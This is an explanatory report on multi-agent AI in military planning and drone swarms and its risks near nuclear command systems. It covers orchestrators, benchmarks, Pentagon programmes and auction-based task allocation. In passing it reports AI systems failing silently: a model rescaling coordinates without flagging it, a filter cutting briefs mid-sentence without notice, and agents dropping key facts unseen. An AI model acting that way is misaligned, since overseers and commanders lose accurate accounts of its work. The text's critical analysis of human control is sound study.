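# Multi-agent AI systems in military missions and their risks near nuclear forces

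## What multi-agent military AI is and what lies near nuclear forces

In multi-agent military AI, armed forces use several AI systems that work on one mission and pass results to one another. Some are purely software and read intelligence, draft plans and assign tasks. Others steer drones, boats or ground vehicles. Very little of this work directly concerns nuclear weapons, but it is relevant to nuclear risk because a conventional mission can encounter an opponent's nuclear forces, and reports that software agents write can reach the people who decide on nuclear use.

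### One mission

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a small civilian system that has flown only in simulation, but a military reconnaissance mission would need similar parts. An operator types one sentence asking for a check on some houses, one of which might be on fire. An agent at the ground station uses an older aerial map to choose which buildings to inspect and marks them as waypoints, fifteen at most. It shows the waypoints to the operator, divides them among up to five drones and sends the drones out. Each drone has its own agent, which runs a small vision model on a camera image every 16 metres to estimate the probability that flames or smoke are visible. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the image goes back to the ground station with its coordinates.

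An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools or machines. The ground-station program is an agent, since nobody told it which houses to inspect. Two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether they cooperate, as these do, or compete, as the agents of two opposing forces would. The ground-station agent is also an orchestrator, meaning the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The search-and-rescue system in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) divides the work more finely, among five agents. Besides an Event Agent, it has a Coordinator that acts as orchestrator, a Spatial Agent that supplies target coordinates, a Swarm Agent that turns those coordinates into movement requests for particular drones, and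 a Summarizer that tells the operator in plain words what the system has done.

The fire-search system and its variants (wildfires, road collisions, oil spills) found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the 11 failures, the ground agent put no waypoint near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the vision model missed it. A mission sent back a median of 37 images, and in the wildfire runs little more than half of them showed the fire. The simulations had no wind, battery limits or enemy trying to hide, and the team set its detection thresholds on the same maps it tested on, so the success rate is poor evidence of how the system would perform on a battlefield.

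The Pentagon wants a military version of the same idea. In January 2026 it opened a contest worth up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes it as a search for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into tasks for a mixed fleet of vehicles. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the guidance to companies includes sample orders, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" and an order to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. The programme had advanced by 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays an announcement by the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense now uses). The department will publish results only when the contest ends, so outsiders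 cannot yet judge how well the software works.

### Software agents, swarms and fixed rules

People tend to call the whole of such a system an "AI drone swarm". That hides three quite different things.

The newest kind is the agent that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt its way to a goal in a complex environment with little supervision. Agency requires some autonomy, but a system can be autonomous with almost no agency, like a sea mine that detonates without human approval. Agency rises with the complexity of the surroundings and the goal, the system's independence in carrying out its task, and its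 ability to adapt, so there is no sharp line at which a program becomes an agent.

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate partly by exchanging information with one another. It does not need a language model. The drones in the fire search barely count as a swarm, despite the system's name, because the ground station assigns their routes instead of the drones working them out among themselves.

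Older automation follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. Much of it remains in the newest systems. In the fire search, a fixed rule assigns the waypoints to drones. It takes the farthest waypoint first, gives it to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that waypoint added, and repeats. Sautenkov and colleagues had earlier let the language model write this part of the code, but they stopped using it for the geometry after one model rescaled the coordinates without flagging the change, which shifted every route.

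*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) goes further, using a small language model only to convert a spoken order into a structured list of constraints and targets and leaving the rest to conventional planning algorithms. The paper's reasons are that large models in distant data centres respond too slowly for live supervision of a swarm, and that their output varies and sometimes includes made-up content. The Pentagon's trials may divide the work similarly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. This division limits what a language model can get wrong, but a conventional algorithm will still carry out an order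 that the model has mistranslated.

Rule-based planning programs such as STRIPS and NOAH worked out sequences of actions towards a goal decades ago, as Rickli and Knappe point out. Language models can also take orders in ordinary words and cope with situations for which no programmer wrote a rule. But their behaviour is harder to predict, so engineers still put fixed rules around them.

In April 2026 the same two researchers still judged many real-world uses of such agents experimental. Two months later an unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that many defence offices were beginning to deploy the agents, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). This is one official's opinion, though that official works in security rather than sales.

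### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Two phrases dominate the debate about control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the fire search, the operator is in the loop for take-off if the drones wait on the ground until the operator accepts the waypoints. If the drones take off without waiting for approval but the operator can call them back, the operator is on the loop.

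The words "a given action" matter in that definition because one system can have a person in the loop for one step, on the loop for the next and not involved at all in the step after that. In the fire search, nobody reviews the images that fall below the threshold. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that its Agent Network, a set of software agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, a person is in the loop for the strike, but the agents still do the scanning and draft the options from which that person chooses. How much control the final approval gives that person is a separate and harder question.

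### From warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and pass orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes NC3 from the narrower term "nuclear command and control", which refers to the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. Shanahan, a general who formerly ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is one of the few writers on the subject to have worked in both AI and nuclear command and control.

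The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of around 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile in flight. The warning system uses these two independent sources because they rely on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that much of the detection and tracking is already semi-automated, but people interpret the data and judge the threat.

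If the warning looks serious, the President joins an emergency conference call. The defence secretary and the country's most senior officers describe the possible attack and the options for responding. They also cover the chance of achieving the aims and the diplomatic and legal consequences, according to the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The President alone then decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion paper on launch authority. The President proves his identity with a personal code. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and from there to bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Aircraft stand ready to serve as command posts and relay orders to submarines if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

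A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. That limit applies only if the President wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, and a President willing to wait would have far longer.

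A state can wait to respond if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it expects to survive an attack and remain available for retaliation. Missile submarines at sea are the standard example, and mobile launchers on land serve the same purpose. An enemy that cannot destroy such a force has little to gain from attacking first. The state that owns it also does not have to treat an ambiguous warning as a real attack, which matters because the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War.

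Both benefits depend on confidence that the force would survive an attack, and a state can lose that confidence without being attacked. Shanahan argues that AI able to find submarines or mobile launchers reliably would weaken that confidence and strengthen the temptation to strike first in a crisis. The argument comes from deterrence theory and concerns a capability that may or may not arrive, but it explains why even an unarmed search mission can alarm a nuclear power.

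### Three degrees of closeness

AI agents can operate at three levels of closeness to nuclear weapons. These levels are adapted from Shanahan's distinction between AI inside the nuclear command system and AI in neighbouring systems or in tools that seem remote from it.

The first degree consists of agents inside NC3. These would include agents that weigh sensor data within the warning system, prepare options for the President's conference, or route the resulting orders.

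Agents at the second degree feed information to NC3 from outside. One might sort satellite pictures for an intelligence agency or condense a week of reports into a page. Its output may pass through several offices before reaching a nuclear briefing, and Shanahan warns that the leaders there may not know that AI shaped what they are reading.

The third degree covers agents running conventional missions that affect nuclear forces. For example, the agents in the fire search could look for truck-mounted missile launchers instead of burning houses. The operator may want only to find conventional missiles, but if some of the trucks carry nuclear ones, the other side sees a hunt for part of its second-strike force.

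Agents at the second and third degrees are nuclear-adjacent, meaning they work outside the nuclear launch chain but can affect nuclear forces, their warning systems or the decisions of their leaders. The boundaries are not clear-cut. Some American military satellites carry communications for both nuclear and conventional forces, an example of what specialists call entanglement, and Shanahan notes that even the fullest official descriptions of NC3 omit many systems that connect to it. The degrees describe where an agent sits, not how dangerous it is. An agent inside NC3 would presumably face the closest scrutiny, while a third-degree agent that plans reconnaissance may face no nuclear review.

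No public evidence shows that an AI agent in any country has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. American policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. These statements don't prove what secret systems do, and much less is public about the other nuclear states than about the United States.

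Efforts to put AI of any kind into NC3 appear modest. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3. Nine months earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. That assessment now looks a little too strong, and perhaps did even then. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force weed out false missile tracks. The Space Force's missile-warning radars and satellites are part of NC3. However, a filter for false tracks is very different from an agent that pursues goals.

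The second degree consists of plans. The Defense Innovation Unit has announced that it will develop technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and to spot connections analysts might miss.

If Scharre and Depp are right about the Pentagon's priorities, most of the activity is in the third degree. The new agents are meant for planning and operations, and the American military has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. The low priority of nuclear AI is therefore only partly reassuring. It keeps agents away from the launch chain for now, but they may still affect nuclear forces from outside it.

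## How software agents plan and manage a mission together

Before a headquarters acts, its staff turns an order into a plan. American doctrine starts with mission analysis, in which officers review the available information and define the problem by listing the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks, and what the commander still needs to know. They then write courses of action, which are proposed plans for the commander to decide on. Once the operation starts, the work becomes battle management, which means tracking events and reassigning sensors, forces and tasks as things change. AI agents can now do parts of this work. The designs mostly copy the human staff, with agents for different specialities and an orchestrator in charge.

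### From an order to a draft plan

Suppose a headquarters must get a supply convoy through a strait to an allied port. This example is invented, but its steps resemble those in published systems. An opponent's brigade keeps truck-mounted anti-ship missiles along one shore. According to a single line in the intelligence annex, the brigade may also operate nuclear missiles. That possibility has little to do with moving ships, but a commander would badly want to know about it before approving an attack on the trucks.

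The orchestrator receives the commander's guidance as ordinary text, along with the planning documents. For *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models do mission analysis, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues built practice packets of ten to twelve documents, the longest about the length of a short novel. The orchestrator uses such a packet to list the subtasks, assign them to agents and decide their order. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes an orchestrator that alternates between reasoning and acting. Each action is a question to a helper agent, a call to a fixed function or a revision of earlier work. Its instructions also specify which subtasks depend on others. In the convoy case, no agent can estimate the fuel until the route has been chosen.

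The orchestrator's messages look more like forms than conversation. In *MadAgents* (2026), a civilian system, the orchestrator names the recipient, briefly explains its decision and sets how much reasoning effort the recipient should spend on the instructions.

The intelligence agent usually gets a narrower set of documents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a team of agents that two students built for an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Their intelligence agent received only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. It returned a written account of the terrain and of where the enemy probably was, a list of high-value targets, the gaps in the intelligence, and a table of what to collect next. It couldn't draw maps, only describe them. For the convoy, such an agent would return a few pages about the shore and its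 missiles. It would include the line about nuclear missiles only if it judged that line relevant to ships.

The logistics agent takes the route and the list of ships and returns quantities of fuel, days at sea and shortfalls. It should return these as data because the next program has to calculate with them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) extends this approach to the whole problem, which its agents write in a formal planning language and pass to a conventional solver. The solver rejects any file it can't process, but a valid file can still misstate the problem. If the file describes an easier problem, the solver would return a correct plan for that one instead. The orchestrator's instructions tell it to watch for versions that loosen the goal or turn a firm constraint into a penalty after the fact.

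A legal agent reads the rules of engagement and the legal annexes and returns what the force must and must not do. Some limits convert easily into data, such as a closed area on a map, but others don't. In one *MA-Bench* scenario, American forces protect civilians in Cuba while the staff also prepares plans for regime change that nobody has yet approved. The commander wants the two kept apart "in fact and in perception". That instruction doesn't fit into a table, so it has to be passed on as prose, and any later agent can omit it.

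A planning agent combines all of this into two or three courses of action. A simulation agent then converts each one into the units, positions and times that a simulator accepts, and gets back figures such as ships lost and days of delay. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper by Scale AI, which sells such systems, describes agents that read the results and start further runs with changed variables. The results reflect only what the simulator's designers modelled. If they left out how the opponent's leaders would interpret an attack on those trucks, the option that destroys every truck may well score highest.

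Finally, a critic agent reads the drafts and the simulation results and returns objections as text, and the orchestrator either sends the plan back for changes or passes it on. A critic that sees only the draft can catch contradictions but not omissions. In Weist and Kepley's exercise, the agent that assembled the final briefing (it was not a critic) worked only from the other agents' products, not the original documents. The briefing lacked risk assessments, among other things, and Weist and Kepley traced the missing parts to gaps in the instructions they had given the agents. In the convoy case, if the intelligence agent had dropped the line about nuclear missiles, no later agent without the original documents could have restored it, and the commander would have had no sign that it had existed.

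Data is easier to check than text, because a program can reject a table with a missing column. Text can carry a doubt or a political sensitivity, but each agent that rewrites it may shorten it. This problem is worse on long jobs. In *MadAgents*, the controlling agents share one conversation history and rely on a shared summary when it grows too long. The developers also remove each agent's private reasoning before the others see the conversation, because leaving it in led the orchestrator to keep calling the same agent with almost the same instructions.

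### One boss, several layers or a debate

In the convoy team, every specialist reports to one orchestrator. A hierarchy would put section heads in between, much as an army staff does. Alternatively, the specialists could read one another's work and argue until they agree. The messages each arrangement needs for one round of work can be counted, assuming six specialists and, in the hierarchy, two section heads.

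| | Central orchestrator | Hierarchy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12: a request and a reply for each specialist | 16: the same, plus a request and a reply for each section head | 30: each specialist writes to the other five |
| Time | Slowest specialist, then one merging step | Slowest specialist, then two merging steps | One full pass for every round of argument |
| Weak points | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, and each section head for its share of the work | The group may never settle, or may settle on a shared mistake |

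With twelve specialists, the central orchestrator's traffic only doubles, to 24 messages, while the debate's rises to 132. But the central orchestrator has to read every reply. *OptAgent* (2026), which manages buildings, has an orchestrator, 11 specialists, and a "concierge" agent that talks to the user. To reduce reading, its orchestrator first drafts a rough plan from little more than the names of the agents and their tools, so it chooses specialists based on very little information.

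A hierarchy reduces the load on the agent at the top, which in the example handles four messages instead of twelve. The drawback is that each finding is summarized one more time on the way up. Armies have long faced the same trade-off, but a human section head can ask what a sentence meant, while a software section head can do so only if its designers have given it a way to ask.

Debate takes the most computation, and it helps least when all the agents run on the same model, because they tend to miss the same things. *IFPV* (2026) uses a form of checking that takes less computation. Four agents (a Pathfinder, an Analyst, a Planner and a Validator) turn a commander's intent into sequences of actions for several platforms, and a simulator tests the result against an opposing force. The system improved mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7% compared with a language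 model that wrote the plan in a single step. This is decent evidence that planning in stages and checking the result works better than a single attempt, but weaker evidence for using several agents, because one model with the same number of attempts and the same simulator might have achieved much of the same improvement. No human staff took part in the comparison.

Any of these arrangements can go wrong when one agent fails without reporting it. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, its content filter cut off every brief on one scenario and four of five on another, mid-sentence and with no refusal message. In a team, an orchestrator would have to detect that the document was incomplete. A section head might summarise the partial text into a paragraph that looks complete.

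The best way to divide jobs among agents is also not obvious. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), a commentary by an enthusiast for military agents, cites test results from the research group METR. In all six attempts, one advanced model solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but it then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An orchestrator that assigns work by how hard a person would find it will sometimes choose badly.

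### What armed forces are using

The most widely used American platform in this area is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran began. In March the deputy defence secretary directed officials to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, and the Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. Many of Maven's users may never use an AI agent, but a platform with so many users makes it easy to introduce agents widely. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during the Iran campaign (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*,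 2026).

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, builds on the same Palantir technology. The Department of War also names a second company, Lumbra, which makes software for orchestrating AI agents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project, with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command as partners. In its announcement, the department promises commanders options "within seconds" but gives no test results. Much of the announcement is in the future tense, including a commitment to rigorous testing during development and fielding, so the launch looks more like the start of a project than the delivery of a finished system.

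The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says Agent Network covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The Pentagon says the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, but within that limit they could still help with nearly every other step.

Thunderforge is meant for slower, larger-scale planning. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead it, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. DefenseScoop (2025) listed the early uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the system would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. Microsoft supplies language models,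 and the defence company Anduril is connecting Scale AI's model to its own simulation software.

It is hard to tell how much of this works today. In its July 2026 paper, Scale AI describes agents "already working in U.S. combatant commands", but also a latest generation "under development and testing". Both can be true if the commands are using an early version. The company would let agents act alone only where the action is urgent and reversible, and its examples are redirecting surveillance, ranking alerts and drafting courses of action. It would require explicit human authorisation for anything escalatory or lethal. Surveillance is a questionable example of a reversible action, because an opponent who has watched a drone search for mobile nuclear launchers will still remember the search after the drone turns back.

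The Army is going further in one narrow field, network operations. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a handful of jobs. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network. People then check their work and retrain them before letting them operate in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The head of the command said that none of the agents had strayed so far, and that the Army would loosen the restrictions step by step as the agents learned. Such agents could save time, since planning for a cyber protection team can take three to four months, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, an Air Force research partnership.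 The Accelerator has taken a more cautious approach than the Army with its own tool, which drafts the plans and reports while a person accepts or rejects each change.

Less is public about Chinese work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job the university said would take human planners 48 hours. These figures are the university's own, and they measure the system's speed, not the quality of its assessments.

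### Does a faster staff write better plans?

The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, in April 2025, in which companies and Air Force programmers spent two weeks building small tools alongside the people who would use them. The second tested software that matches weapons to targets. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports early results in which the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams, with about the same accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025), however, reported that some of the software's plans were not viable. The tools avoided obvious errors, such as sending tanks on air missions,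 but subtler mistakes take more expertise to catch.

The software did much better in the third experiment, in September 2025. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and experts could have used 97% of those from the best tools. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

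That is a big gap, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The scenario also combined several services and domains in a way that Air Force training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense pointed out in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), so the problem was unfamiliar to the human planners. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team on a problem that both had prepared for. "Viable" is also a modest standard, since a workable plan can still be a bad idea. Finally, the published results don't establish that any of the tools was a team of agents, so they are evidence about planning software in general.

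Weist and Kepley's exercise used a team of agents. Fourteen students took about five hours to do a mission analysis in the normal way, while two students with agents took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. That is roughly 70 person-hours against four. Weist and Kepley put the agents' briefing at 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and graphics. But they defined 100% as an exact match with the human product, so a better answer would have lost points for being different. They don't say who did the scoring, and they ran the exercise only once. The exercise shows that two people with agents can produce most of a staff briefing quickly, but it provides little evidence of the briefing's quality.

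*MA-Bench* directly assesses the quality of briefs written by language models. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for ten invented crises, and a language model graded briefs from twenty models against them. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Together, the models met 58% of the requirements for facts that a single document stated outright and 33% of those for judgements that a planner had to infer. They did fairly well on the limits of the mission (72%) and badly on working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31%). Six in ten failures were omissions. Each brief also made three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Setting the models to reason harder barely helped.

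The benchmark included no briefs written by human staff, so nobody knows whether officers would score higher than 62%. The four planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately. The test also covered single models, and a critic agent with access to the original documents might recover some of what a first draft leaves out. Still, omission seems to be the failure that a chain of agents is least able to repair. Scores rose when the researchers lifted their 3,000-word limit, so the limit had made the models leave out some of what they could have reported. Each summary that one agent passes to another can lose information in the same way.

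Scale AI advertises a more favourable figure in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, its sponsored page on Defense One, which offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%" and promises results from Thunderforge. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an item in Breaking Defense, reports more narrowly that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups, in a test by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Neither source gives the number of teams or explains how quality was judged, so the 36% remains a vendor's claim until the study appears. Mission analysis is also only the first part of planning, so finishing it 36% faster would not by itself cut total planning time by 36%.

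Much of the evidence comes from Scale AI, which employs three of the four people who wrote *MA-Bench* and one of the two who wrote *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the second paper, in which Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend sustained experiments with agents. Scale AI sells planning agents and gains little by understating what they can do, which is a reason to take the benchmark's unflattering results more seriously than the paper's recommendation. Users also seem to have mixed views. In *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) reports that some early results in the services have fallen short of the hype.

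Scale AI observes that staffs often drop wargaming first in a crisis because it takes days or weeks. If agents save that time and the staff uses it for wargames, the plan may well improve. But a commander can also use the saved time to act sooner, in which case the plan gets no extra checking.

Producing more options doesn't solve this. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem. In practice, software has to shorten the list before the officer chooses. For the convoy, it might rank the options by ships lost and days of delay. The line about nuclear missiles would affect that ranking only if someone had set the software to include it.

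## How groups of drones divide the work among themselves

An approved plan still leaves open which drone flies where. Suppose the convoy's commander wants three stretches of the shore searched. Someone or something has to assign drones to stretches and reassign them whenever one breaks down. A ground station can do this, as in the fire search, but only while it has a working radio link to every drone, and an opponent will try to jam those links. Drones in a swarm do at least part of the assigning themselves.

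### The best assignment

Engineers call this problem task allocation and treat it as a problem of optimisation. They give every pairing of a vehicle and a task a value, which might combine the importance of an area with the chance of finding something there, minus the fuel and danger of the trip. Then they look for the set of pairings with the highest total:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

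Here $v_{ij}$ is the value of sending vehicle $i$ to area $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the vehicle goes there and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, each vehicle takes at most one area and each area counts only once, however many vehicles visit it.

Take three vehicles and three areas, with invented values:

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Vehicle 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
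| Vehicle 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The obvious method is to take the highest number first, which assigns vehicle 1 to A for 9. The highest number left is 6, for vehicle 3 at B, so vehicle 2 gets C for 4, and the total is 19. The best assignment totals 20, with vehicle 1 at B, vehicle 2 at A and vehicle 3 at C. Vehicle 1 scores 2 less than before and vehicle 3 scores 1 less, but vehicle 2 scores 4 more.

There are six ways to assign three vehicles to three areas, one to each, and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten vehicles to ten areas. A central computer can find the best assignment without trying them all, using fast exact methods that mathematicians have had since the 1950s. The problem becomes much harder when each vehicle visits several areas in turn, because the value of each stop then depends on the route. The computer also needs up-to-date values from every vehicle, and jamming can cut off its contact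 with the vehicles.

### Auctions without an auctioneer

In an auction method, each vehicle calculates its own values for the tasks and sends them as bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms that remove the need for a central auctioneer. In the simpler one, each vehicle takes one task and keeps a list of the highest bid so far for every task and the vehicle that made it.

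In the example, vehicle 1 first bids 9 for area A, vehicle 2 bids 8 for A, and vehicle 3 bids 6 for B. The vehicles exchange lists and keep the higher bid for each area, so vehicle 2 loses A. Its 3 for B can't beat vehicle 3's 6, so it bids 4 for C. After one more exchange, the three lists match and the vehicles set off. The total is 19, the same as a central computer would get by taking the highest number first. The auction can't reach the total of 20 because vehicle 1 would have to give up a task it has won.

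Vehicles 1 and 2 don't need a direct link if vehicle 3 can pass the lists between them, although relaying takes longer. On a fixed network, the number of exchanges is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of hops between the two vehicles farthest apart, so three tasks and two hops take at most six exchanges.

The second algorithm, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each vehicle take several tasks. A vehicle builds an ordered list, its bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that raises its total value most, provided its bid beats the highest one it has received for that task. The vehicles then compare bids. A vehicle that loses a task also drops every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids assuming it would do the lost task. It then resumes bidding from the shortened bundle.

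Choi and his co-workers proved that the vehicles will settle on an assignment without conflicts, worth at least half as much as the best possible one. The algorithm usually does much better than half, as in the example, where it gets 19 out of 20, but it can come close to that minimum. If vehicle 1 values A at 10 and B at 9.9, while vehicle 2 values A at 9.9 and B at nothing, the auction sends vehicle 1 to A and scores 10. Sending vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A would score 19.8. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves the same minimum for a newer method that is also greedy.

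The guarantee depends on a condition called diminishing marginal gain. The marginal gain of a task is the value it adds to the tasks a vehicle already has, and it must never grow as the bundle gets longer. If $S$ is a smaller set of tasks, $T$ is a larger set that contains it and $e$ is a further task, the condition is

$$f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{e\}) - f(T)$$

where $f$ is the value of a set. Many searches fit this fairly well, because a second look at the same place usually adds less than the first. Finding a distress beacon by taking its direction from two places does not fit, since one direction alone is nearly worthless and the second is worth a great deal once the first exists. In such cases bids can rise as a bundle grows, and the vehicles may keep outbidding each other without settling.

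Engineers have found ways around this. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, handle tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, another task gets done. Their vehicles can bid optimistically, assuming that another vehicle will take the matching task, or pessimistically, waiting until one has. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies the bundle algorithm to satellites, adjusts the bids that break the condition so that the satellites can still reach agreement. Even then, one test for when to stop bidding left too little computing time to schedule the observations, and a swarm under attack would have less time than a satellite operator.

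### When messages go missing

Suppose vehicle 2 never receives vehicle 1's bid for A, either directly or through vehicle 3. Vehicle 2 still lists its own 8 as the highest bid for A, so it flies there. Vehicle 1 receives vehicle 2's bid of 8, but its own bid of 9 is higher, so it flies there too. Vehicle 3 takes B, and no vehicle goes to C. The second visit to A adds nothing, so the group earns 9 + 6 = 15.

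Neither vehicle can tell that something is wrong. If all three vehicles reported the value they expected to earn, the ground station would get a total of 9 + 8 + 6 = 23, which is more than the best assignment can earn. Comparing destinations would reveal the clash immediately, but vehicle 2 would need the link that has just failed to do this.

Losing a vehicle can leave a task undone rather than done twice. If vehicle 1 wins A and then crashes, its bid of 9 stays on the other vehicles' lists, so the two survivors keep to B and C, for a total of 10. If they knew about the crash, they could take A and B for a total of 14. Designers can make old bids expire, but then a vehicle that has only flown behind a hill loses its task while still on the way there, and two vehicles can again end up doing the same task.

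The algorithm of Choi and his co-workers works well when vehicles have different information about the scene, because they only need to agree on the bids. But *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) points out that bundle methods such as this one need a stable set of vehicles for the bidding to settle, so they work less well when the group changes. In the paper's alternative, each vehicle works out at every decision which tasks it can still do and which ones others have probably taken. It resolves conflicts only with its neighbours, so the group never has to wait for everyone to agree. But the vehicles' estimates generally differ, so two that are out of range of each other can still choose the same task.

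There is little evidence from real flights. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* describes a defensive swarm that formed a barrier in the path of incoming drones and remained effective after two of its own drones temporarily lost connection. This is the company's own account, and the task was forgiving. A barrier stays mostly intact when two drones briefly lose contact, but a search may miss part of its area.

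Armed forces are also working on the links themselves. Defense One (2026) reported that an American team, testing defences against the kind of drone attack seen in Ukraine, flew drones that used directional antennas, frequency hopping or fibre-optic cable. Operators in Colorado also used the mobile phone network to launch drones against targets in Florida. Radio jamming doesn't affect fibre-optic cable, but the cable connects a drone only to its operator, not to other drones, so one of the best protections against jamming is of little use to a swarm.

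### Learning to coordinate

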